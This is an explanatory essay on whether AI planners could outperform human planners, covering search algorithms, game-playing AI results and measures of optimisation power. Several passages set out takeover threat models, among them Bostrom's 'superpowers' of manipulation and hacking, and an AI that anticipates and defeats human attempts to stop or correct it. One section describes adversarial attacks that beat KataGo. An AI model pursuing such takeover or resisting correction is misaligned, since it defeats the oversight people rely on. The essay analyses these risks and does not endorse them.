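# How far a powerful AI planner could outperform unaided human planning

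## What does it mean for an AI to plan better than people?

A planner, which engineers also call an optimiser, is any system that predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some objective. People plan when they pick a route to work or draw up a national budget, and chess programs do it when they choose a move. Machines have already surpassed people at chess and Go, where even the best human players offer no meaningful competition to software on an ordinary laptop (Barak and Edelman, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*). It is much less clear whether AI could open a similar gap in business, politics or war, and people disagree partly because they mean different things by "better at planning".

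Planning has four parts. A planner needs a world model, which is its internal means of predicting the results of an action. It needs a way to generate options, since it cannot choose an action it never considers. It needs a way to score the predicted results against an objective. And it needs to revise the plan as events unfold, because some of its predictions will be wrong. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) that writing down a plan achieves little, because the best plans are often "try X, see what happens, iterate".

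A product launch shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a small company can launch a new kettle in November, for the Christmas trade, or in March. Its managers think a November launch has a 60% chance of selling 10,000 kettles and a 40% chance of selling only 2,000, because bigger brands may crowd them out. They think a March launch would almost certainly sell about 6,000. The two dates are the managers' options, and the forecasts come from their world model. If they score each date by average sales, November scores 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 2,000 = 6,800 kettles, compared with 6,000 for March, so they choose November.

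Now suppose the company can afford to make only 5,000 kettles. In November it would sell all 5,000 if things went well and 2,000 if they went badly, which averages 3,800. In March it would sell all 5,000. March is now the better choice, even though nobody's forecasting skill has changed. Access matters in the same way as money. If no large retailer will stock the kettle, the company can't carry out even a brilliant November plan. A more capable planner would still have to find a way around the shortage, though it might manage to, for instance by persuading a lender.

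The objective can also be wrong, regardless of how good the plan is or whether the means exist to carry it out. Kettles sold are easy to count, but the owners presumably want a company that stays solvent. A planner that maximised only sales would have good reason to price the kettle below what it costs to make. That can bankrupt the firm, but it is sometimes sensible, and Barak and Edelman use selling at a loss to gain market share as an example of advice that an AI system could explain to managers. The sales count is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but can differ from it. A stronger planner with a poor proxy may do the wrong thing more effectively. So when a launch fails, the fault may lie with the plan, the means to carry it out or the objective, and when one succeeds, the success alone does not show which of them was responsible.

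### Better than which people?

"Better than people" can mean at least three things: better than a single person, better than the best organised group, such as a well-run company or a military general staff, or better than people aided by AI. The first two count as unaided human planning so long as no AI system forecasts, searches or advises. In the third, people use AI systems for forecasts, options, analysis or checking, but make the decision themselves.

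Ngo's post gives a precise way to state the first two comparisons. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly human breadth.) A one-hour AGI would have to beat experts at sitting exams or giving legal opinions, a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals, and a one-month AGI at carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup. For groups, Ngo adds a second number, so that a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. When he thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo the whole of humanity working together for a year. Writers use "superhuman" for the whole enormous range from beating one expert who has a month to beating eight billion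 people who have a year.

One of Ngo's forecasts shows how much the answer depends on which people the AI is compared with. He gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 AI systems would beat any human at writing down effective multi-step plans for the real world. When readers disputed this, he explained that he meant performance across many domains at once. He expected AI to write better business plans than any individual could, averaged over every business that has hired the consultancy McKinsey. Because nobody knows every industry, a system with decent knowledge of all of them could win that contest and still lose to the specialist in each one. It could also lose to McKinsey, which can send a different specialist to each client. In the same list, Ngo expected the best humans to stay ahead at robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days, so even against a single person his answer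 differed between writing a plan and carrying it out.

It is hard to define how much time the human side gets. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could answer many string theory questions in one second that were far beyond the AI of the day, by drawing on intuitions that took him years to build. Ngo replied, about a similar case, that it is unfair to pick questions an expert has already been studying, and that the proper test is the month of research itself. That seems right for a benchmark, but a veteran executive's five-minute decision about a kettle also draws on decades in the trade, and anyone comparing planners has to decide whether to count those decades.

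The comparison changes again when people have AI help, because their planning then improves as AI improves. Barak and Edelman argue that AI-aided people are the right comparison for an AI system that makes its own long-term plans. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. An AI system could plan better than every unaided corporate board but have little or no advantage over the same boards once they had good forecasting tools, so a finding about one group cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

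### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary for how a machine might exceed human thought comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes three forms. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines each in its own entry. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

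Each form would help a planner in a different way. Speed would let it work through more options before a deadline. In *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace suggests that someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Speed wouldn't shorten the wait for real-world results, though. A fast planner could compare thousands of prices for the kettle overnight but would still have to wait weeks to see whether customers bought it.

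Having more people helps most with work that splits into parts, such as studying forty national markets at once. The drawback is that people working on different parts have to communicate, and Grace observes that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, the company reacts no faster than the nearby employee. Any intelligence the organisation contributes came months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures that put the employee there. This suggests that a fast AI planner would have its largest edge over an organisation in situations the organisation had not prepared for.

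Adding more minds may also bring less than proportional gains. A member of the reading group reported, from counts that were not available online, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The member blamed poor organisation, saying that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Either explanation would account for the decline, so the counts cannot establish how well a very large group of AI planners would work together.

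Quality is the most interesting form for planning but the least precise. A planner of higher quality might think of options that no human group would think of, or predict events that no human group could predict. Bostrom explains the idea by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. Barak and Edelman compare speed to a processor's clock speed and collective intelligence to massive parallelism, but they find quality "not well defined" and guess that it would emerge from enough of the other two. Grace similarly points out that it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of an intelligence by ten would mean. One way around the problem is to measure a planner by its results. For example, its optimisation power is a measure, in bits, of how unlikely a result at least as good would have been by default.

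Bostrom is confident that machines can go much further than brains in all of this. His reasons, as Grace summarizes them, include hardware components ten million times faster than neurons, signals that travel about two million times faster, and software that people can copy and edit at will. He also thinks that any one of the forms could eventually develop the others. The hardware ratios compare only component speeds, and nobody has shown how to convert them into an advantage in planning.

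*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, covers a later chapter of the book and lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world. "Strategizing", the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, is the closest to planning. The rest are intelligence amplification (the system improves its own intelligence), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Several of these are ways to get resources, such as hardware and money through hacking, or supporters through manipulation. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, which presumably includes whatever AI tools other people have.

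The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book that Grace quotes, doubts the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom starts from the observation that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answers that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a person is to a mouse. An elephant is presumably much more intelligent than a mouse, but it doesn't control how mice live. The objection concerns what machines could do with greater intelligence, and leaves open whether they will become much more intelligent than people.

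### The strategically superhuman threshold

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the AI discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a lower bar than Bostrom's. It defines a strategically superhuman agent as one that is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The post argues that terms like AGI and superintelligence do not pick out the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous. For example, a system that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube does not match humans at every task, but this hardly limits it if it can pay or persuade a person to solve the cube.

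Strategic capacity, on the post's account, has at least three components in today's world:

- accurate modelling and prediction of the world in some broad domain, and especially of individual people and groups;
- skill in dealing with people, which covers persuading and manipulating them, handing work over to them and forming coalitions;
- the ability to make plans that hold up over several years, to gather the resources for them, and to change course smoothly when circumstances do.

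The author associates these skills with world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. The skills include prediction and adjusting plans, which are part of planning as defined above, but also coalitions and resources, which a planner needs in order to act. The list does not specify an objective, so an agent could qualify whatever it was trying to achieve.

The definition deliberately covers the ability to act as well as the ability to reason. One reader objected that a badly controlled agent on a laptop, with hardly any money to spend, would pose no threat to humanity. The author replied that such an agent would qualify only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups, and that a system sealed inside a simulation with no effect on the physical world has zero strategic power, however well it reasons. A system could therefore cross the threshold because someone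 gave it a large budget, without planning any better than before.

Another reader pointed out that if AI tools make the best human groups stronger, an AI agent has to be stronger still to beat them, and perhaps no agent ever will. The author accepted this and compared it to the invention of crowdfunding, which let people coordinate in new ways. But the author was not very hopeful that people could stay ahead this way, since AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements.

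The post acknowledges that the threshold is as vague as the other milestones, and its author hopes to make it more precise. The definition currently includes no test, so it does not settle whether an AI agent is strategically superhuman if it beats the best companies at launching products but loses to the best diplomats at ending a war.

The comparison matters for catastrophic risk because people normally survive bad plans by noticing the harm and stopping whoever is causing it. An AI that planned better than every human group and pursued a harmful objective might foresee and defeat attempts to stop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Each step of this argument needs examining. Can AI systems plan better than the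 best human groups outside games, and is the real world predictable enough for that advantage to matter? Would the advantage remain if people planned with AI help? Could the system obtain the money, access and cooperation its plans required, or manage with less? Would its objective be harmful? If so, would the system resist correction, or could its designers build it to defer to human judgment?

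## How do people look ahead, and how do machines do it differently?

Someone who plans several steps ahead has to consider what each action would lead to, what they could do after that, and so on. Researchers draw this as a decision tree, in which every branch is a possible action. The number of steps a planner looks ahead is its planning depth. With b options at each step and a depth of d steps, the tree contains b^d sequences of actions, because every extra step multiplies the total by b.

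Suppose the managers of the kettle company can do one of five things each month: cut the price, raise it, advertise, court a retailer or wait. Over a year they have 5^12 possible plans, or about 244 million. Someone who considered one plan per second without stopping would need almost eight years to consider them all. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (five by each player) gives 35^10 lines, or nearly 3 quadrillion. A computer that examined a billion lines per second would need about a month to look ten moves ahead and more than a century to look twelve moves ahead.

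People and machines both consider only some of the possibilities when they plan. They differ in which ones they leave out and in how many they can consider before they have to act.

### What people leave out

People imagine the future quite slowly. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), describes brain recordings in which step-by-step simulation took around 800 milliseconds per step, or about 75 steps a minute. The brain also produces much faster sequences, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, but researchers don't yet know whether these serve a different function.

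People can save effort by not planning at all. In the two-step task, the best-known experiment in the field, people make two choices in a row to earn money, and the first choice usually leads to one set of options but occasionally to another. Someone who uses a world model will treat a reward differently if it came after the rarer set, while someone who repeats whatever earned money last time won't. People's choices show a mixture of the two. Some researchers dispute this interpretation, arguing that a sophisticated form of habit learning could produce choices that look like planning.

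When people do plan, they stop early and skip branches. In one experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, participants moved through a network of choices in which each move won or lost money, and the best route required accepting a large loss to reach later gains. Participants explored several branches but pruned the unpromising ones, and they broke the problem into subtasks. Pruning saves a lot of thought, but someone who stops looking after a large loss misses the gains that follow. In another experiment, people traced a path through a lattice of disks that scrolled down a touchscreen, and earned more for larger disks. Under pressure, they preferred to look fewer steps ahead or update their plan less often rather than judge the disks less precisely.

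People also simplify the problem itself. A manager planning a kettle launch might think in terms of "get a retailer" and "build up stock", and leave the dozens of smaller decisions inside each subgoal until later. With five such subgoals and three ways to reach each, there are 3^5 = 243 plans to consider, far fewer than 244 million. But the manager may miss a plan that doesn't fit these subgoals.

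These shortcuts can be sensible when thinking takes up valuable time. Suppose another hour of analysis has a 10% chance of changing a manager's decision, and a change would be worth £500 on average. The hour is then worth £50, so a manager whose time costs £80 an hour should stop thinking and act. Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, worked out the best strategies for a planner who faces this trade-off at every step. They then tested people on a task that required clicking on a location to see what it was worth, so the clicks recorded the order in which people considered the options. Familiar shortcuts, such as following the most promising line first, were close to optimal in some versions of the task and poor in others. People changed their strategy to suit the version, and no single shortcut explained their behaviour as well as the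 optimal model did. People also departed from the model in systematic ways, which Callaway and colleagues suggest may reflect mental limits that it doesn't include.

### Do experts look further ahead?

Psychologists have argued about how people look ahead since the 1940s, mostly by studying chess. Adriaan de Groot asked players to describe their thoughts as they chose a move. He found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger players remembered positions better. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that players reconstructed real positions better than scrambled ones, and proposed that players store the board as familiar patterns, or chunks. On this view, a master finds good moves mostly by recognising them. But other experimenters found that time pressure, or counting backwards during play, hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts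 also rely on search.

Chess is so complex that researchers still have no model of how an individual player plans. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is easy to learn but has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search it exhaustively.

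Van Opheusden and colleagues built a computer model of a player and fitted it to people's moves. The model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a free square beside them. It then extends the most promising sequence of moves, scores the resulting positions, and repeats. To reproduce human mistakes, it skips some patterns at random, adds noise to its scores and drops branches that look bad. The researchers checked the model against people's choices, response times and eye movements.

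In the laboratory, 30 people played over five sessions. The fitted planning depth increased as players became more skilled, and the researchers found the same relationship in a much larger set of games from a mobile app. Better players also overlooked fewer patterns. This is good evidence that people can learn to look further ahead, although the depth is estimated from the model, not observed directly. It doesn't settle the argument about chess, where one proposal is that deeper search turns novices into experts but pattern recognition separates experts from grandmasters.

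Strong players are also better at choosing when to think. Kuperwajs and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much a deeper search would improve move choice in positions from 12.5 million online games. They found that players spent longer on positions where planning helped more, and that this effect was larger among stronger players.

### The planning fallacy and the limits of groups

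Looking further ahead doesn't help much if the forecasts are wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it in 37 psychology students finishing their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. When asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they gave an average of 48.6 days, about a week less than they took.

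The students' error was in their world models. They imagined how the work would go and gave too little weight to how long their past work had taken. Imagining more steps would not have corrected this, because each step would have come from the same optimistic model. An outsider who knew only how long previous theses took might well have made a better forecast.

Groups can correct some individual errors. In a 2006 study, Laughlin and colleagues asked people to crack a code in which ten letters stood for ten digits by proposing sums and seeing the answers. This is a small planning problem, because a well-chosen sum reveals more than a poor one. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone, but groups of five did no better than groups of three.

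Planning in a group also has drawbacks. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found in 1987 that people who brainstormed together produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, largely because they had to wait for one another to finish talking. A group that plans this way has fewer options to choose from. Discussion can also make the planning fallacy worse. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) found that people who discussed a joint task predicted an earlier finish than they had individually, because they concentrated on how the project would succeed. A company can reduce these losses by collecting ideas and forecasts separately before the meeting, so a casual group is a low baseline for what a well-run organisation can do.

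### How a machine searches the tree

The first strong chess programs also left branches out, but they always reached the same answer as a full search to the same depth, whereas human pruning can miss the best plan. They chose the move whose worst outcome was least bad, on the assumption that the opponent would always make the best reply. A program that follows this rule can drop a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than another it has already examined, without working out how much worse. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the ten-move chess search from nearly three million billion lines to about 100 million in the best case.

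The program still has to judge the positions where it stops, and in early programs people wrote the rules for this. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), learned to judge positions itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes how it combines a neural network with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by averaging many simulated continuations. For each position, the network produces a probability for every legal move, as a first guess about where to look, and a value for the position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

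Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the part of the tree that the program has built so far. To select a move a, the program computes

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

for every option and takes the highest. Q(a) is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves from that position together. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has neglected, and c sets the balance between them.

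Eventually the simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree. The program adds the position to the tree and runs the network to evaluate it. It then backs the value up along the path, updating the average for every move. It reverses the sign at each step because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

A small example shows how the search changes its mind. Suppose there are two moves, c is 1, and the program has run nine simulations:

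| | Network's probability | Tries | Average value | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.7 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.40 |
| Move B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.375 |

The program tries A again. This time it finds a strong reply for the opponent, and the new position is worth only −0.40. The average for A falls from 0.10 to about 0.03, and its score falls to about 0.31. The score for B has risen slightly, to 0.39, so the next simulation goes to B. Over hundreds of simulations, the program mostly tries the few moves whose averages stay high. It then chooses the move it has tried most often.

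Training uses the same search. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, using 800 simulations for each move, and records which moves the search favoured and who won. The training software then adjusts the network so that it gives those moves higher probabilities and its values get closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, which gives the network better examples to learn from. AlphaZero started with random moves and played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours.

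AlphaZero's search broadly resembles the model of human players in four-in-a-row. Both score positions with learned patterns and look deeper along promising lines. But AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while a person takes most of a second to imagine one step. A person's step may contain more than one of AlphaZero's positions does, so the ratio of these speeds is only a rough guide to the difference in planning ability. AlphaZero also doesn't get tired or miss patterns through lapses of attention.

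### Training can replace search

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played examined about 60 million positions per second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero still won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost six, with the rest drawn. Its network was good enough at picking promising moves that it could play well while examining far fewer positions.

Andy Jones measured this trade-off between training and search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and varied the computing power used for training and for search during play. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. So if a program needed 1,500 simulations per move, one with ten times the training would need about 100,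 and one with a hundred times the training would need about seven, close to the point where the trade-off ends because almost no search is left to remove.

Training uses compute once, but search uses it at every move, so a program that will make many decisions usually needs less compute overall if it has had more training. Search is more useful when a hard decision comes up rarely, or when the situation is unlike anything in training. Jones's ratio comes from a small game with perfect information and may differ elsewhere. People make a similar trade-off when years of practice let a chess master see a good move at a glance.

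### The record against people

IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on alpha-beta pruning and fast hardware, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo first learned from records of expert human games, which its successors did not use.

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. Hidden information makes planning harder, because a planner doesn't know which position it is in and its own moves give away information. It also can't settle on one best move. The Stratego researchers told Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that when a player bluffs more often, the opponent comes to expect it and each bluff is worth less. Poker programs dealt with this first. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), Libratus beat four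 leading players in 2017, and Pluribus later extended the result to six-player tables.

Machines took longer to master Stratego, a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and tries to capture the other's flag. A player sees where the enemy pieces stand, but learns what a piece is only when it fights. Each player can set up the pieces in more than 10^33 ways. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates that the game has 10^535 possible states, compared with 10^164 for poker by the count in Physics Today.

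DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash won 84% of its games against leading players on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and reached the platform's all-time top three. DeepNash chose each move directly from what its network had learned, without any search, because its designers thought that tree search could not cope with so many hidden possibilities.

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that brought search back. A second network uses the opponent's play to estimate where each hidden piece is, and the program then searches from the likely arrangements. In July 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) adds that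 Ataraxos won 39 games and lost two against top players at the world championship. The series with Niemeijer lasted three weeks, so he had time between games to study the program for weaknesses.

Ataraxos was also cheap to train, at under $8,000 in total. Training took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, plus four days on another four for the network that predicts hidden pieces. The researchers estimate that repeating DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million. The cost of superhuman play in a given game can therefore fall several hundredfold in a few years. The results don't show how much search contributed, because the two programs differ in their training methods as well as in their use of search.

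Generals.io is a faster game in which two players expand their armies across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and try to capture each other's general. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory. Capturing a castle weakens a player's army for a while but increases production for the rest of the game, so good play requires investment as well as tactics. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops, so a careful player can infer what the other is doing out of sight.

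Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fairly small network, with about 15 million parameters, for seven days on four processors. It learned without human games, and its only reward was for winning or losing. Over two months on the public Generals.io ladder, it won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and topped all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom players regard as the best of all time, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating, by 32 to 18. These are clear leads but far from total domination, since Mithraaaa still won about one game in four. Each turn lasts only half a second, which gives a person little time to think, so part of the lead may come from speed. The result doesn't show who would win if both sides had a minute per move.

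The Generals.io program chooses moves directly from its network, as DeepNash did, so it is unclear whether it plans at all. Straka and colleagues examined the network's behaviour after the two armies had met but before the enemy general was visible. One part of the network put its greatest weight on the 3-by-3 block of squares containing the general on 32% of turns, and on that block or a neighbour on 79%. Random guesses would have scored 1.6% and 12%. The network seems to hold something like an estimate of where the general is, although the researchers did not establish that this part affects its moves. An older program, Human.exe, plans much more visibly. Each turn it runs through about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order and plays the first that applies. It lost all 13 of its rated games against the newer program.

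Other results suggest the methods are fairly general. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports superhuman play in a version of chess where players can't see most of the enemy's pieces. *Student of Games* (2021) used one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives pursue a hidden fugitive. RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* reports that Ataraxos's designers adapted its methods to Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

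Machines have not clearly surpassed people at some games. Clubic notes that the program that beat world champions at bridge in 2022 played a version without the bidding, in which partners exchange information about their cards. Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, reached the top 10% of players in an online league, and its creator described it as human-level. Bridge and Diplomacy both depend on communication between people who only partly share interests or information, which is also a large part of planning in business and politics.

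### Superhuman programs that lose to odd play

A program can beat every champion and still have a weakness that a much worse player can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes such a weakness in KataGo, a leading Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

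The attacking program was not good at Go. Its most effective trick was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then slowly surrounded. KataGo misjudged the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. Having KataGo search much more made the attack less effective but did not stop it. The trick also worked on other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

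KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this sort to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others by training a new attacker against each. The version trained on those positions lost 91% of games. The second version had been trained against a series of attackers over nine rounds, with a new attacker trained after each round, and it lost 81% of games to the next one. The third used a different kind of neural network, in case the old design caused the weakness, and lost 78%. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

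These results matter because a win rate is an average over the opponents a program has met, while its worst case is its result against the opponent best able to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, provided the players take each side equally often. DeepMind trained DeepNash to aim for such a strategy and described the result as very hard to exploit. But in large games a program only approximates one. Self-play also covers only the positions that two copies of the program tend to reach, which for KataGo were unlikely to include the ring.

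The attackers did have an unusual advantage, because they could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked until something worked. Niemeijer had nothing comparable in his three weeks with Ataraxos. People trying to defeat a hostile AI planner might get only one attempt, and could not count on finding a weakness in time. Even after thousands of good decisions, a planner that people depend on could still make a disastrous one in a situation that rarely came up in training.

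### What games supply

Each of these programs had advantages that the kettle company's managers lack. The rules of a game give a program a perfect world model. AlphaZero can compute exactly how a move will change the board, so only the opponent's reply is uncertain. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in their simulator, and it matched the official game on every square at every turn. The managers have no such simulator of the kettle market. If they searched a tree of future prices and rivals' responses, each step would rest on a guess, and errors in the early guesses would carry through to every later step. The rules of a game also define every option, and a move in Generals.io is one of fewer than 5,000 possibilities. The managers have no complete list of options, and the best plan for the kettle might be one that no one in the company has thought of.

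Games also have a clear score. The Generals.io program learned from the result of each game, scored as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and capturing a general leaves no doubt about who won. The managers' sales count is only a proxy, and a better measure, such as whether the company is still solvent in five years, would come too late to learn much from.

Finally, a program can restart a game as often as it needs to, while the kettle company gets only one Christmas a year and can't try again if it goes bankrupt. The Generals.io simulator can run more than 40 million turns per second on one processor, which is about eight months of play at normal speed. The researchers could also make the game easier at first. An untrained program, which moves at random, almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so they started the two generals a few squares apart and increased the distance as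 the program improved.

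## How can planning ability be measured on one scale?

A game shows which of two players is better, but it doesn't measure the gap in a unit that would also apply to planning a kettle launch. A common scale would need units that always stand for the same amount, as one degree Celsius does at any temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has such units. A model that gains ten points on a benchmark may have become far more capable or hardly changed.

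Researchers can score planners numerically in several ways. Optimisation power measures how unlikely a result was, Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another, and a task time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Researchers have no general way to convert one of these measures into another.

### Optimisation power

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a very general measure. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best, counts those at least as good as the one achieved, and divides by the total. The planner's optimisation power, in bits, is

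−log2(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose the kettle company could end up with any of eight results and gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best result would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, explains that each further bit halves the share. If someone tosses three coins and wants as many heads as possible, three heads scores 3 bits, because it happens one time in eight. Two heads scores 1 bit, because half of all tosses do at least that well.

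Yudkowsky also allows for ranking plans by their expected results, which avoids giving a bad plan credit for good luck. Suppose the managers find a plan in the top 1 in 1,000 of all possible plans, and an AI system finds one in the top 1 in 1,000,000. The managers' plan scores log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, and the AI system's scores about 20. The AI plan is a thousand times rarer, but it isn't necessarily twice as good. Its value depends on how profits vary across the possible plans:

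| Market | Plan in the top 1 in 1,000 (10 bits) | Plan in the top 1 in 1,000,000 (20 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Profits cluster around the average | £809,000 | £975,000 |
| A few plans earn far more than the rest | £316,000 | £10 million |

In the first market, profits follow a bell curve with an average of £500,000 and a standard deviation of £100,000, and the extra 10 bits raise profit by about a fifth. In the second, every plan earns at least £10,000, and each time the profit level doubles, only a quarter as many plans reach it, so the extra 10 bits multiply profit by about 32.

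### The choice of default

Counting every outcome equally makes little sense when some are much more likely than others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the planner does nothing or takes some ordinary action. A score of two bits then means that the default chance of an outcome at least this good was one in four.

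The choice of default can matter more to the score than the planner's skill. Suppose the company sells 10,000 kettles. If the default is a launch date and price picked at random, the chance of selling that many might be 1 in 1,000, and the managers would score about 10 bits. If the default is what a typical kettle company would do, the chance might be 1 in 4, and they would score only 2 bits. Comparing an AI system with people therefore requires the same default for both. Quantilisers, which are planners that choose at random among the better ordinary actions, also start from a default.

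The score also depends on how outcomes are ranked. A campaign that sold kettles below cost might be in the top 1 in 1,000 for sales but in the bottom half for the company's solvency. It would then score 10 bits on the first ranking and less than 1 bit on the second.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that the measure changes with what the observer knows. Someone who understood a planner perfectly would never be surprised by its results, and so would seemingly have to conclude that it did no optimising. Another commenter replied that the relevant surprise is how unlikely the result would be without the planner. This answers the objection about knowledge of the planner, but the score still depends on what the observer knows about the default. Suppose an analyst learns that the kettle company's main rival had already gone bankrupt, and raises the default chance of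 selling 10,000 kettles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The managers' score falls from 10 bits to about 3, although they did nothing differently.

Another commenter thought that working out the default distribution was "the entire problem, basically". In a simulator, researchers can estimate this distribution by running the same situation many times without the planner. But they would need well over a million runs to confirm a score of 20 bits, because only about one run in a million would do as well by chance.

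### Attempts to include value

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also looks for a version that reflects how much better one result is than another. One candidate measures value from the worst possible result, then calculates what share of the default expected value comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose the company has an equal default chance of making £0, £1 million, £2 million or £3 million, and it makes £3 million. That result accounts for 3/(0 + 1 + 2 + 3), or half, of the expected profit, so it scores 1 bit instead of the 2 bits it scores on the original measure.

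However, this score depends on the worst result in the list, even if that result can't happen. If we add a £1 billion loss with a probability of zero, the four profits, measured from that loss, become £1,000 million, £1,001 million, £1,002 million and £1,003 million. The highest is now about a quarter of the total, so the score rises to about 2 bits, although the company's prospects haven't changed.

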